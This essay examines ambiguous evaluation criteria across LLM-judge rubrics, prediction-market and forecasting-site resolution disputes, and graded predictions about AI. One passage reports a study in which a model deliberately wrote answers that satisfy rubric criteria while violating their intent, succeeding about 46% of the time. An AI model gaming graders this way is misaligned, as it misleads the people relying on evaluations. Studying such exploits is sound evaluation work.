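A 58-year-old tells a chatbot that their chest has felt tight and their left arm has ached since this morning, and asks whether they overdid it at the gym. In one answer, the chatbot calmly explains that it can't examine them and that a strained muscle is the most likely cause, although a heart problem is possible. It advises them to rest, see a doctor if they feel no better in two weeks, and call an ambulance if they faint or struggle to breathe. In another answer, it just tells them to call an ambulance now, because these symptoms can mean a heart attack.

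| Condition | Calm answer | Urgent answer |
|---|---|---|
| States something it can't know from the message | Pass | Fail |
| Names a serious possible cause | Pass | Pass |
| Lists at least two further symptoms that would call for an ambulance | Pass | Fail |
| Recommends contacting a medical professional or service | Pass | Pass |
| Presents no diagnosis as certain | Pass | Pass |

Attentive graders would agree on all ten verdicts. The calm answer scores 5 out of 5 and the urgent one scores 3. Yet the calm answer is dangerous, because the user already has symptoms that call for an ambulance.

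"Appropriately cautious" could mean careful about making claims or careful with the user's safety. The original judges may have disagreed because they read the phrase differently. The rewritten criterion mostly has the first meaning, although nobody decided that it should.

One repair Roy and colleagues use is a clause specifying what not to reward. Here it could be "fail any answer that suggests waiting when the message already describes an emergency", which would fail the calm answer. This reintroduces judgment, because a grader has to know which symptoms amount to an emergency, but that question is narrower than what counts as cautious, and a clinician can answer it in advance.

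More specific criteria can also be easier to satisfy without meeting their intent. Roy and colleagues had a model try to write answers that would score well on a criterion while violating its intent. About 46% of attempts succeeded against the rubrics their system first produced, compared with 30% and 33% for two less specific sets of rubrics. They think the specific wording gave the attacking model a precise target. However, the rubrics also differed in other ways. The exploits were confirmed by a model, and people agreed with about 73% of those it flagged.

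### An arbitrary reading or a shared bias

Two things could explain why judges agree more without becoming more accurate. The editor may have resolved each ambiguity by choosing a different reading from the human graders. Or the judges may share a bias that people lack, so that clearer criteria help them converge on the same wrong grade.

The evidence for a shared bias comes mainly from grading with rubrics that nobody had rewritten. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLM judges with three human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. The figures are average correlations between pairs of graders.

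| Criterion | Between judges | Between people | Between judges and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but much less well with people. The gap would not have been so large if the judges' errors had been independent. Judges came closer to people on task quality, which raters could check against definite requirements. Agreement between judges and people was 88% of the agreement between people on task quality, compared with 58% on linguistic acceptability and 66% on hallucinations. Averaging more judges did not help, because the average moved toward what the judges had in common.

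Several judges can also overlook the same fact. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes a pitch to investors for a for-profit school-tutoring company in China, a business the country had banned in 2021. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the pitch 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus scored it 9.3, and both praised its professional presentation. When the judges had to set out relevant background knowledge before grading, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7, but Gemini still gave it 9.9. Rewording criteria such as "persuasive" or "well structured" would not have exposed the problem.

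But judges can share a bias because they all read the criteria the same way. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three model judges were all stricter than human experts about whether answers satisfied rubric items, probably because the models and the experts treated partly satisfied items differently. One more sentence in the rubric could settle whether a partly satisfied item counts as met. On JudgmentBench, the judges erred toward leniency instead, so no single correction for model strictness would work on both.

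Song and colleagues also show how much agreement a common rubric can create by itself. When judges wrote their own rubrics, their scores correlated at only about 0.24. Giving them only the same list of headings accounted for 62% of the agreement they reached with a fully shared rubric.

In the SummEval result, an arbitrary reading seems to explain what changed better than a shared bias does. The editor worked on sub-criteria where the judges had disagreed, so a shared bias can't explain why they came to agree. The edit must have moved some of them to another reading. A shared bias better explains why agreement with experts was only moderate before any editing. Both explanations can also apply together, because the editor is a language model and may choose the reading that language models tend to adopt.

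An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the editor a few human grades for each contested sub-criterion. If the main problem is an arbitrary choice of reading, the judges' grades should then move closer to the experts', whereas a bias that doesn't depend on wording should persist. Han and Kim recommend a similar approach, using disagreement between judges to find the ambiguous clauses and human labels or the original annotation instructions to decide what they mean. They have not yet tested it.

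## Contested resolutions in forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

Han and Kim could edit a rubric and have every judge start again, but forecasting sites seldom have that option. By the time anyone notices a fault in a question, people have committed probabilities or money to it, so any repair affects who wins. The larger sites have standing procedures for deciding what a question meant, and their records show how often the sites need these procedures and which clauses cause trouble.

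### Who decides the outcome

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, collects probabilities from its users instead of taking bets. Any user can propose a question, and moderators choose and edit the proposals, but only administrators can resolve a question, and they follow the written text whenever possible. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, because forecasters accept them as the basis for their scores when they take part. If two careful readers interpret the criteria in different but reasonable ways, one of them will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own.

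When neither yes nor no would be fair, administrators can resolve a question as "Ambiguous" or "Annulled". They use "Ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, for example because reports conflict, and "Annulled" if the facts are clear but a key assumption of the question turned out to be false. The site has distinguished the two only since April 2023. Both effectively cancel the question, since nobody receives a score.

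Good Judgment Open is a public forecasting site that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. Under the site's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, staff have the final say on every question and normally rely on credible public reporting. In a controversial case, they may post a clarifying note or void the question.

The site also has default rules that fill gaps in individual questions. An event counts from the day it happened, even if the news comes out later. "As of" a date refers to the situation on that date, while "before" covers any time up to it, a distinction the cultured-meat bettors failed to make. Staff use the first published figure even if the source later revises it. They can also look into an obvious error in a named source. When the UN's food agency overstated a figure for Pakistan a thousandfold, staff contacted the agency, which corrected it.

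Polymarket is a prediction market where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Polymarket publishes the rules but leaves decisions about outcomes to UMA, a blockchain protocol. Someone proposes an outcome and deposits a bond, which was about $750 in a dispute described by Galaxy (2026), a digital-asset company. Others have a fixed period to challenge the proposal by depositing their own bond. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* gives this period as two hours to two days. If nobody challenges the proposal, it stands.

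A first challenge usually resets the question so that someone can propose an outcome again. If someone challenges the new proposal too, the question can go to a vote among holders of UMA's digital token, with each vote weighted by the tokens behind it. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), token holders submit their choices in secret and then reveal them, which takes 48 to 96 hours in all, and those who vote incorrectly lose some of their tokens.

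Because no answer key exists, voting "incorrectly" in practice means voting against the winning side. To avoid the penalty, a voter has to predict how the others will vote, much as forecasters on an unclear question have to predict how the arbiter will rule.

### What each remedy does to the forecasts

Annulling a disputed question protects people who relied on a reasonable reading of it, and doing so consistently stops anyone from gaining by guessing which reading the resolver will choose. But it also removes the scores of forecasters who were right, and a site that annuls its hard questions will rank people mainly on the easy ones.

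Under Polymarket's usual process, a question can end in yes, no or an even split. A split pays 50 cents a share instead of refunding the purchase price, so someone who bought yes at 10 cents gains 40 cents, while someone who paid 80 cents loses 30. The possibility of a split therefore distorts prices. If there is a 20% chance of a split, and otherwise a 10% chance that the event happens, a yes share is worth 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50, or 18 cents.

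Markets with several possible winners can be even stricter. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), a study of arbitrage on Polymarket, mentions a market on the 2024 World Blitz chess championship. The organisers declared Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi joint winners, but the system allowed only one outcome to be true. Polymarket can't reverse a result once UMA has finalized it, though Galaxy notes that the platform refunded traders after a disputed 2024 market about Barron Trump.

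Clarifying an ambiguous question allows it to still be resolved. If the clarification comes before anyone knows the outcome, all forecasters can adjust to it, and it may prevent a long dispute. If it comes after the event, it is in effect a ruling. Polymarket describes its notes as "additional context" that UMA voters should consider, but according to Galaxy, voters treat the notes as binding and have never overturned one.

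A council is better suited to questions that depend on expert judgment. For some important questions that may be hard to resolve, Metaculus names a Resolution Council of one or more people with relevant expertise, who determine the outcome if the criteria are not enough to settle it. As with Prelec's panel of Russia experts, the question can then keep a vague but important phrase, though forecasters must partly predict how the council will interpret it.

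When token holders vote on a result, no single company formally controls it. But the voters don't have to publish reasons, so a ruling gives little guidance to the next person who writes a question. Galaxy reports that UMA's precedents are in community archives and chat threads that most traders have never seen.

### How often questions run into trouble

Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. That figure includes questions cancelled because reports conflicted or an assumption failed, as well as those that were badly worded.

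*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructs Polymarket's record from blockchain data up to the end of November 2025. The record covers 185,550 questions, 159,447 proposed outcomes and 1,604 disputes. Polymarket also issued 1,549 official clarifications after setting questions up, affecting 1,350 questions.

| Event | Number | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes, all rounds | 1,604 | 159,447 proposals | 1.0% |
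| Disputes after a reset | 253 | 1,477 replacement requests | 17% |
| Questions with an official clarification | 1,350 | 185,550 questions | 0.7% |

Disputes are rare on Polymarket, but once a question has been disputed and sent back for another proposal, a further dispute is much more likely. This would fit a small group of questions being hard to settle and the rest being routine. Questions disputed a second time also took much longer to settle, with a median of 2.8 to 3.7 days from the second dispute to settlement, depending on the version of Polymarket's software.

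Polymarket's 1% dispute rate and Metaculus's 8% annulment rate don't show that Polymarket's questions are clearer, because they measure different things. A dispute means somebody objected, whereas an annulment means the resolver gave up on the question. A badly worded question may pass without dispute because the event was clear-cut, or because too little money was at stake for anyone to risk a bond. The sites also host different kinds of questions, and many of Polymarket's are about sports results and cryptocurrency prices.

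The dispute rate also varies between versions of Polymarket's software. Nechepurenko found that 2.6% of first proposals were disputed on an older version and 0.26% on the newest. The newest version can restrict who proposes an outcome, which could reduce careless proposals even if the wording of questions stayed the same. The mix of questions may also have changed. Galaxy counted over 1,150 disputed markets in 2026 by early June, more than in all of 2025, but without the total number of markets, it is unclear whether the dispute rate rose.

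The timing of clarifications can also mislead. Nechepurenko matched clarifications to the technical requests that start UMA's process, and 83% of the matches fell after the request but before anyone proposed an outcome. Polymarket's software usually creates the request when it sets up the question, so this interval can include the event itself and the argument about it. The figure therefore doesn't show how many clarifications came before the outcome was known, because the blockchain doesn't record when the event happened or when the news came out.

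### Three disputed clauses

In 2025 Polymarket offered a market on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would appear in public in a "suit" between May 22 and June 30. Trading volume exceeded $200 million. At a NATO summit in June, Zelensky wore a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers. Some traders considered this a suit, but others said it lacked traditional elements such as a tie or a matching set. People proposed and disputed both outcomes, and UMA's voters eventually chose no. Traders complained that a few large token holders had imposed a subjective reading, though UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur rejected accusations of manipulation. "Suit" was a vague criterion because the rules did not specify which borderline outfits counted.

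The word "invade" caused a similar argument in January 2026, after US forces entered Caracas, seized President Nicolás Maduro and flew him out of the country. Polymarket's rules on a US invasion of Venezuela required a military offensive "intended to establish control" over some part of the country. Traders who had bet on yes could point to the armed attack on the capital and to President Trump's statement that the United States would "run" Venezuela. On a narrower reading, the troops had come to capture one man and leave, not to control territory. Polymarket adopted that reading and told traders in a note that the raid did not qualify by itself. The clause left unclear what kind of control counted, and it made the answer depend on what the US government intended.

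The third dispute concerned Strategy, a company known for buying and holding bitcoin. Polymarket ran a series of contracts on whether it would sell by various dates. Under its rules, the contract for May 31, 2026 would resolve yes if Strategy "sells any of its Bitcoin" by 11:59 p.m. that day, with information from the company and blockchain data as the main evidence. On June 1, the company disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31 for about $2.5 million.

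Traders who had bought yes thought the filing settled the matter, because it came from the source named in the rules and dated the sale before the deadline. The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) quotes one who argued that if the evidence also had to appear by May 31, Polymarket would have closed the market that day. The other side replied that nobody had confirmed a sale by the deadline. Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* reports that some UMA token holders defended a no resolution for the same reason.

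The price of yes jumped from 10 cents to about 80 after the filing. Polymarket then added a note that read, "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Within seconds, yes fell below one cent. Two proposals to resolve the market as no were challenged, and the question went to a final review by UMA's token holders, who also decided on no. The decision was formally theirs, but Polymarket had already told them in its note how to read the rules.

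The rules were incomplete because they set a deadline for the sale but not for evidence of it. The original wording better supports a yes resolution, since it did not require an announcement by May 31. Galaxy calls the note a retroactive rule change. It held yes shares and so had an interest in making that claim, but its argument relies on text that anyone could read before betting. On Good Judgment Open, the default rule about event dates would have favored a yes resolution. The site's version of the Brier score adds the squared errors for yes and for no, so it runs from 0 to 2. A forecaster who had put 90% on a sale would have scored 0.02 under a yes resolution, compared with 1.62 if staff had resolved the question as no, as UMA's voters did, and no score if they had voided it.

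### Wording or events

If wording causes disputes, a careful reader should be able to tell in advance which questions are likely to be disputed. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested whether language models could do this. They gave four models the rules and timestamps, but no news, for 549 disputed Polymarket markets and 549 randomly chosen undisputed ones. The models also received twelve examples, nine of them disputed.

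The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, and found only a third of the disputed markets. Its warnings would be of little use because disputes are rare in practice. If one market in a hundred led to a dispute, only about 1.7% of the markets it flagged would be disputed.

The models did much better after a dispute had begun. Wen and colleagues asked five models with web access to resolve 259 disputed markets using only information from before UMA's decision. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final ruling on 232, or 89.58%. Qwen Max matched 231, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched 228, and the weakest model matched 185.

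Wen and colleagues think disputes arise mainly from events, such as changing facts, conflicting reports and delays in official confirmation, and conclude that the clarity of the rules isn't decisive. Their results count against a simple version of the theory that poor wording causes disputes, in which badly written questions are recognizable on sight and lead to most of them.

But a clause can look clear until an unforeseen event tests it. For example, the Strategy contracts for June 30 and December 31 belonged to the same series as the May 31 contract, and both resolved yes without dispute. A model that read only the rules would have had little reason to single out the May 31 contract. It differed because the company sold just before the deadline and disclosed the sale just after it. That timing caused trouble only because the rules didn't specify whether a later announcement counted. One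 more sentence in the rules would probably have prevented a serious dispute.

The same may be true of HealthBench, where physicians' disagreements depended much more on the particular answer than on the criterion. The suit dispute is also hard to attribute to uncertainty about what happened, since the photographs were public and people disagreed about what to call the clothes.

The prediction test may also understate how much the rules reveal. GPT-4o was right only 40.0% of the time, far too low to be bad luck over 1,098 markets. Reversing all its answers would have given 60.0%, better than any of the four models. The rules and timestamps therefore contained some information about which markets people would dispute, but GPT-4o misinterpreted it. That information may have been something other than clarity, such as the market's subject. Traders may, for example, dispute markets about football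 matches and ceasefires at different rates.

Disputes are also an imperfect sign of ambiguity. A trader with a large position may risk a bond on a weak argument, and Polymarket may have clarified some of the worst rules before anyone disputed them. Both would make disputes harder to predict from wording, even if wording mattered a great deal.

The 89.58% match suggests that most disputed questions had an answer that informed readers could reach, rather than two equally plausible readings. But Polymarket's clarifications and the market price were public before the vote, so a model could have found the likely ruling without interpreting the rules. Wen and colleagues told the models not to use later information but don't describe anything that would have prevented it. They also don't report how many of the 259 rulings were no, so it is unclear how well a model would have done by always answering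 no. A match with UMA also shows only that the model predicted the ruling. In the Strategy dispute, a model that followed the original wording could have been marked wrong.

A better test would give the models both the rules and a possible event, then ask whether more than one answer is reasonable. Question writers could do the same before launch by inventing awkward cases, such as a sale that becomes public a day late. On the present evidence, the faults people find in the wording seem to depend on what happens, so events and faulty wording aren't rival explanations for disputes.

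### Precise criteria and the question people care about

Rules written to cover awkward cases tend to be longer and narrower, and each added condition can move the official answer away from the question people cared about. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question and suggests asking instead for the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. Anyone could look up the score, but a country could lose points for decades without collapsing. A question about whether Congress will pass a specific numbered bill is also easy to settle, but under a strict reading the answer is "no" if Congress passes the same measures as part of another bill.

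Kalshi, a US exchange, ran a market on student-debt forgiveness. Its detailed rules required a law or an executive order, so when the government announced forgiveness by another route, people who had bet on forgiveness lost money. The requirement was clear, but many of them had missed it or hadn't expected it to matter.

A named source can also narrow a question without preventing arguments. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* describes a contract in December 2026 on activity in wallets that the analytics company Arkham attributes to Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor. Relying on Arkham's labels means nobody has to prove who owns the wallets, but two proposals to resolve the contract as "yes" were still challenged. If a label is wrong, the official answer will also be wrong about Satoshi.

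Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, although it makes exceptions for important ones. This also favors questions with a single public source over those that require someone to weigh several pieces of evidence.

Good Judgment Open deliberately makes some questions less specific than it could. Its staff argue that important events can happen in many ways, and that a question limited to one or two well-defined scenarios could miss the event. For military operations, they ask in plain terms whether a country will launch a ground offensive. This wording leaves more for staff to judge after the fact.

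How precise a question should be depends on what the forecasts are for. A site can rank forecasters using narrow questions, even if each one matters little by itself. A loose question with a trusted resolver may be more useful to someone who wants to know whether a war is coming. The same may be true for people who forecast AI progress, where the most important terms are often the hardest to define. A resolver's discretion is harder to defend when millions of dollars depend on it, because losing traders have a reason to dispute any ruling that the question's text didn't require.

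### When voters have money on the outcome

Metaculus and Good Judgment Open don't take bets, so their staff hold no shares in the questions they resolve. UMA's voters may hold shares in the questions they vote on. *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that a Wall Street Journal analysis linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result.

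Barron's (2026) found a much higher figure. In a random sample of 50 Polymarket questions that UMA voters had resolved over four months, 36 (72%) had some voters with active bets on the question. The sample is small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between one in five and 72%. The two analyses may have counted different kinds of disputes or matched accounts in different ways.

In all 36 cases, the votes matched the voters' bets. This doesn't prove that the bets influenced the votes, because someone who honestly believes the rules favor "no" will bet and vote that way. Comparing voters who bet with voters who held no position in the same dispute would be more informative, especially where the rules clearly favored one answer. But losing traders can't tell an honest vote from a self-interested one, which is damaging in itself.

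A conflict of interest is more serious when a few voters cast most of the votes. According to Galaxy, the Wall Street Journal found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a June 2026 dispute over whether an interim US-Iran agreement met a requirement for a "permanent" end to hostilities. Nine token holders controlled half the voting power.

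UMA's designers intended that buying enough tokens to corrupt a vote would cost more than anyone could gain from it. This protects against an outsider who starts with no tokens, but large holders already have theirs. Their main cost would be a fall in the token's value if people stopped trusting UMA. The penalty for incorrect votes doesn't solve the problem either, because it falls on whichever side loses the vote. If the largest holders expect each other to vote no, they can safely vote no even if the market's rules support a yes.

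Unclear criteria make self-interested voting easier to hide. In the Zelensky market, a voter who justified a "no" by claiming that Zelensky never appeared in public would have been plainly wrong, but one who claimed that his jacket was not part of a suit could have been sincere or self-interested. Galaxy recommends fixing the standard of evidence when a market opens and barring anyone with a position from voting on it. The first measure would have prevented the Strategy dispute. The second would be hard to enforce, since a token holder can bet from a different wallet or through a friend.

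## Disputed verdicts on predictions about AI

Many predictions about AI appear in books, blog posts and interviews, where nobody has agreed in advance who will grade them. Even when two people write down the terms of a bet, or a forecasting platform hosts the question, the verdict often depends on the meaning of words such as "general", "routinely" and "correct".

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

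In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted what technology would be like in 2009 and 2019. He later counted 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as correct, or 127 of 147 in another tally. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split the predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark each one from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". Nine volunteers gave 531 marks, 42% of them true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. For a second group, recruited through a volunteering site, the figures were 30% and 57%.

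The two groups had nearly the same instructions, and the second graded all but one of the statements, so the twelve-point gap probably comes from differences between the graders. The instructions left room for such differences. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong told volunteers that resolving unclear terms might be the most important part of the job, and that they should decide for themselves what "many", "most" and "routinely" meant. He also told them not to call an ambiguous statement true just to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt, so they were presumably less generous to him than he was to himself.

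The tallies of 108, 147 and 172 also show that people disagreed about what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. That is one hit out of two if the halves are counted separately, but closer to a miss if they are counted as a single prediction.

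Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019, and 34 volunteers gave 3,078 marks. About half the marks were a flat "false". The standard deviation of the marks for each statement averaged 0.97. It would be 0 if everyone agreed and 2 if half the volunteers chose 1 and half chose 5. The standard deviation of all the marks was about 1.46, so if the steps of the scale count as equal, Krippendorff's alpha was at most about 1 − 0.97²/1.46², or 0.56, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667.

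The volunteers agreed perfectly on only five statements, and marked all five false. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through glasses or lenses. The volunteers disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, about the statement that computation is everywhere, "so a student's not having a computer is rarely an issue". Someone thinking of American universities and someone thinking of poor rural schools could easily give opposite answers, and the word "rarely" doesn't settle which of them is right.

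Small changes to the wording of a date could also reverse a verdict. Under the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, a prediction of a pandemic in 2018 would be false or weakly false, while a prediction of one "around 2018" would be true or weakly true. Kurzweil and his graders never agreed on a judge, so the disagreement between his score and theirs remains unresolved.

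### The bet on image generators

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image generators would soon be able to combine the parts of a description correctly, an ability called compositionality. The terms listed five prompts, such as "Pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball". On June 1, 2025, the best available model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images got the scene "correct in every particular". If he and Vitor disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

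Three months later, Alexander (2022) announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had passed on the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Imagen would not generate people, so he had replaced them with robots. Vitor did not concede. Edwin Chen's data-labelling company, Surge AI, then asked ten of its graders whether each image matched its prompt. Nine approved the best cat picture. The graders split five to five on the best llama picture, partly over whether the globe near the animal's tail was a bell. None thought the basketball player looked like a farmer, and most of the balls looked more orange than red. Alexander retracted his claim.

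| Date | Model | Grader | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Chen | 2 |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | A LessWrong user | 4 |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won | 5 |

Scott Alexander's image generation bet set a clear number of passes but left "correct" vague. *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) restated the condition as "perfectly correct", and Chen rejected a picture of an astronaut and a fox in lipstick because the astronaut wasn't exactly holding the fox. In *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a LessWrong user marked only the raven prompt as a failure. Alexander, grading Imagen 3 pictures from around the same time, also failed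 the fox prompt because he could see no lipstick. The prompt "a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat" was itself ambiguous, since either the man or the cat could be wearing the hat, and some of Surge's graders noticed this.

Forecasters also had to predict Chen's standards. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". The community put the probability at 90%, and the question resolved no. A forecaster at 90% would have had a Brier score of 0.81, but it isn't clear how much of that error came from misjudging image models and how much from misjudging Chen.

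Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) quotes Gwern's ruling that Alexander had clearly won the bet, and that the ball could count as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. The colour didn't change the result, since a grader who insisted that the ball was orange would still have counted four passes. The vagueness of "correct" decided the result only while models were near the threshold of three.

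A second dispute, over what the win proved, is still open. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had met the terms but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them, and the same model failed when Marcus asked for a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads. His objection to the broad claim seems right, because five known prompts are enough to settle a bet but are weak evidence of how the model handles other prompts. Marcus proposed a new bet that such failures would still be "easy to find" at the end of 2027. The terms of that bet would need to define "easy".

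### Tests that come apart from the headline

The Metaculus question on weakly general AI has more detailed criteria and a similar problem. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date when a single unified system could do all of the following:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for chatbots
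- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system knows what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play

Metaculus has also listed the question under a heading that asks about the first "artificial general intelligence system". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means AI that can do the full range of human mental work. A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most office jobs, while a far more capable system could fail because its developer had trained it on more SAT exams than the question allows or because nobody had tested it on *Montezuma's Revenge*. So a forecaster has to predict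 what developers will choose to test as well as what their systems can do.

People have also disagreed about how many of the tests AI has passed. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest because it is the only adversarial one. Metaculus's administrators had ruled that the Turing test must be adversarial and have reasonably well-informed judges, which the original wording did not make clear. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money market tied to the same question, one trader bet on no because of the Atari game and the requirement for a single system. In February 2026, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick said that only the Atari game remained, according to Blockchain News (2026). But if different models passed the other three tests, no single system had met even those.

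When there is a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote. The author chooses the experts "in good faith" (Metaculus, 2023) and needs only one of them to agree. Nobody had triggered a resolution by late October 2025, when the community's estimate was October 17, 2027. That month, the estimate was June 2033 for Metaculus's stricter question about the first "general" AI system, which includes a two-hour adversarial Turing test and robotic abilities. Two newspapers could therefore report "when forecasters expect AGI" and give dates almost six years apart.

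### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI progress month by month and includes many specific numbers. In February 2026 the project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It concluded that quantitative progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most qualitative predictions were on schedule.

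That 65% depends on how the authors combined the results. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the authors trusted these figures less because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The choice of baseline mattered even more for coding time horizons, meaning the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time. Progress was 0.66 times the predicted pace when measured against the curve the authors originally published, which contained an error, and 1.04 times when measured against a central trajectory from their model.

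The qualitative verdicts required looser judgments. The scenario predicted that AI coding agents would take instructions through Slack or Teams. The AI Futures Project found that this was not especially common, but thought "the spirit of the prediction" was correct because people were using agents more autonomously. It left open whether an episode in which xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler" contradicted a prediction that extreme incidents had ended, because users had partly prompted it. The group wasn't especially lenient in grading its own predictions. In a later reply, it said its grade for AI's effect on research speed was arguably too harsh, because it had lowered its estimate of the starting point after publication.

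*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026), an independent assessment, uses a different list of 53 predictions from the scenario. It rates 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. The headline figure is 27 out of 53, or 51%. Excluding the predictions that are not yet testable raises it to 61%, and excluding the emerging ones too raises it to 87%.

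Graders can disagree about whether a prediction came true early or late. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws by itself. The tracker matches this to Agent-2, a fictional model from early 2027, and concludes that it happened about a year early. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) instead quotes a passage set in late 2025, in which training makes an earlier model, Agent-1, a good hacker. Measured against that passage, Mythos was several months late. FutureSearch, which had contributed forecasts to AI 2027, says a story is hard to evaluate for accuracy. The project's main prediction, a rapid takeoff to superintelligence during 2027, remains untested.

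### What forecasters mean by AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" became widespread after Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested it for a book title in the early 2000s, but it still has no agreed definition. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) contrasts four definitions. OpenAI's is based on economic value, the researcher François Chollet's on how efficiently a system learns, Google DeepMind's on a profile of cognitive abilities, and Anthropic's on speeding up research.

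Even DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg are forecasting different things. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that in October Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which most people couldn't do. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that Legg's November forecast was for "Minimal AGI", a term he has used for a system that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. A system that managed ordinary mental work in 2027 but made no great discoveries would therefore fulfil Legg's forecast without showing whether Hassabis was right.

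The two forecasts also differ in form. Once somebody decides whether minimal AGI has arrived, Legg's 65% gets a Brier score of 0.12 if it has or 0.42 if it hasn't. Hassabis gave a range of dates but no probability, so his forecast can't be scored this way under any definition of AGI.

Claims that AGI is already here are even harder to grade. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. When a reporter asked Brockman whether his remark was an official announcement, he replied that AGI was now more of a mission-level or spiritual concept.

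A third party can sometimes make a loose forecast specific enough to score. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* translates Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" into conditions, such as having enough AI capacity to automate perhaps a quarter of the white-collar work in America that can be done remotely. It treats the forecast as clear only if the people who made it accept this description. This condition is sensible because the grader would otherwise be scoring a forecast that nobody had made.

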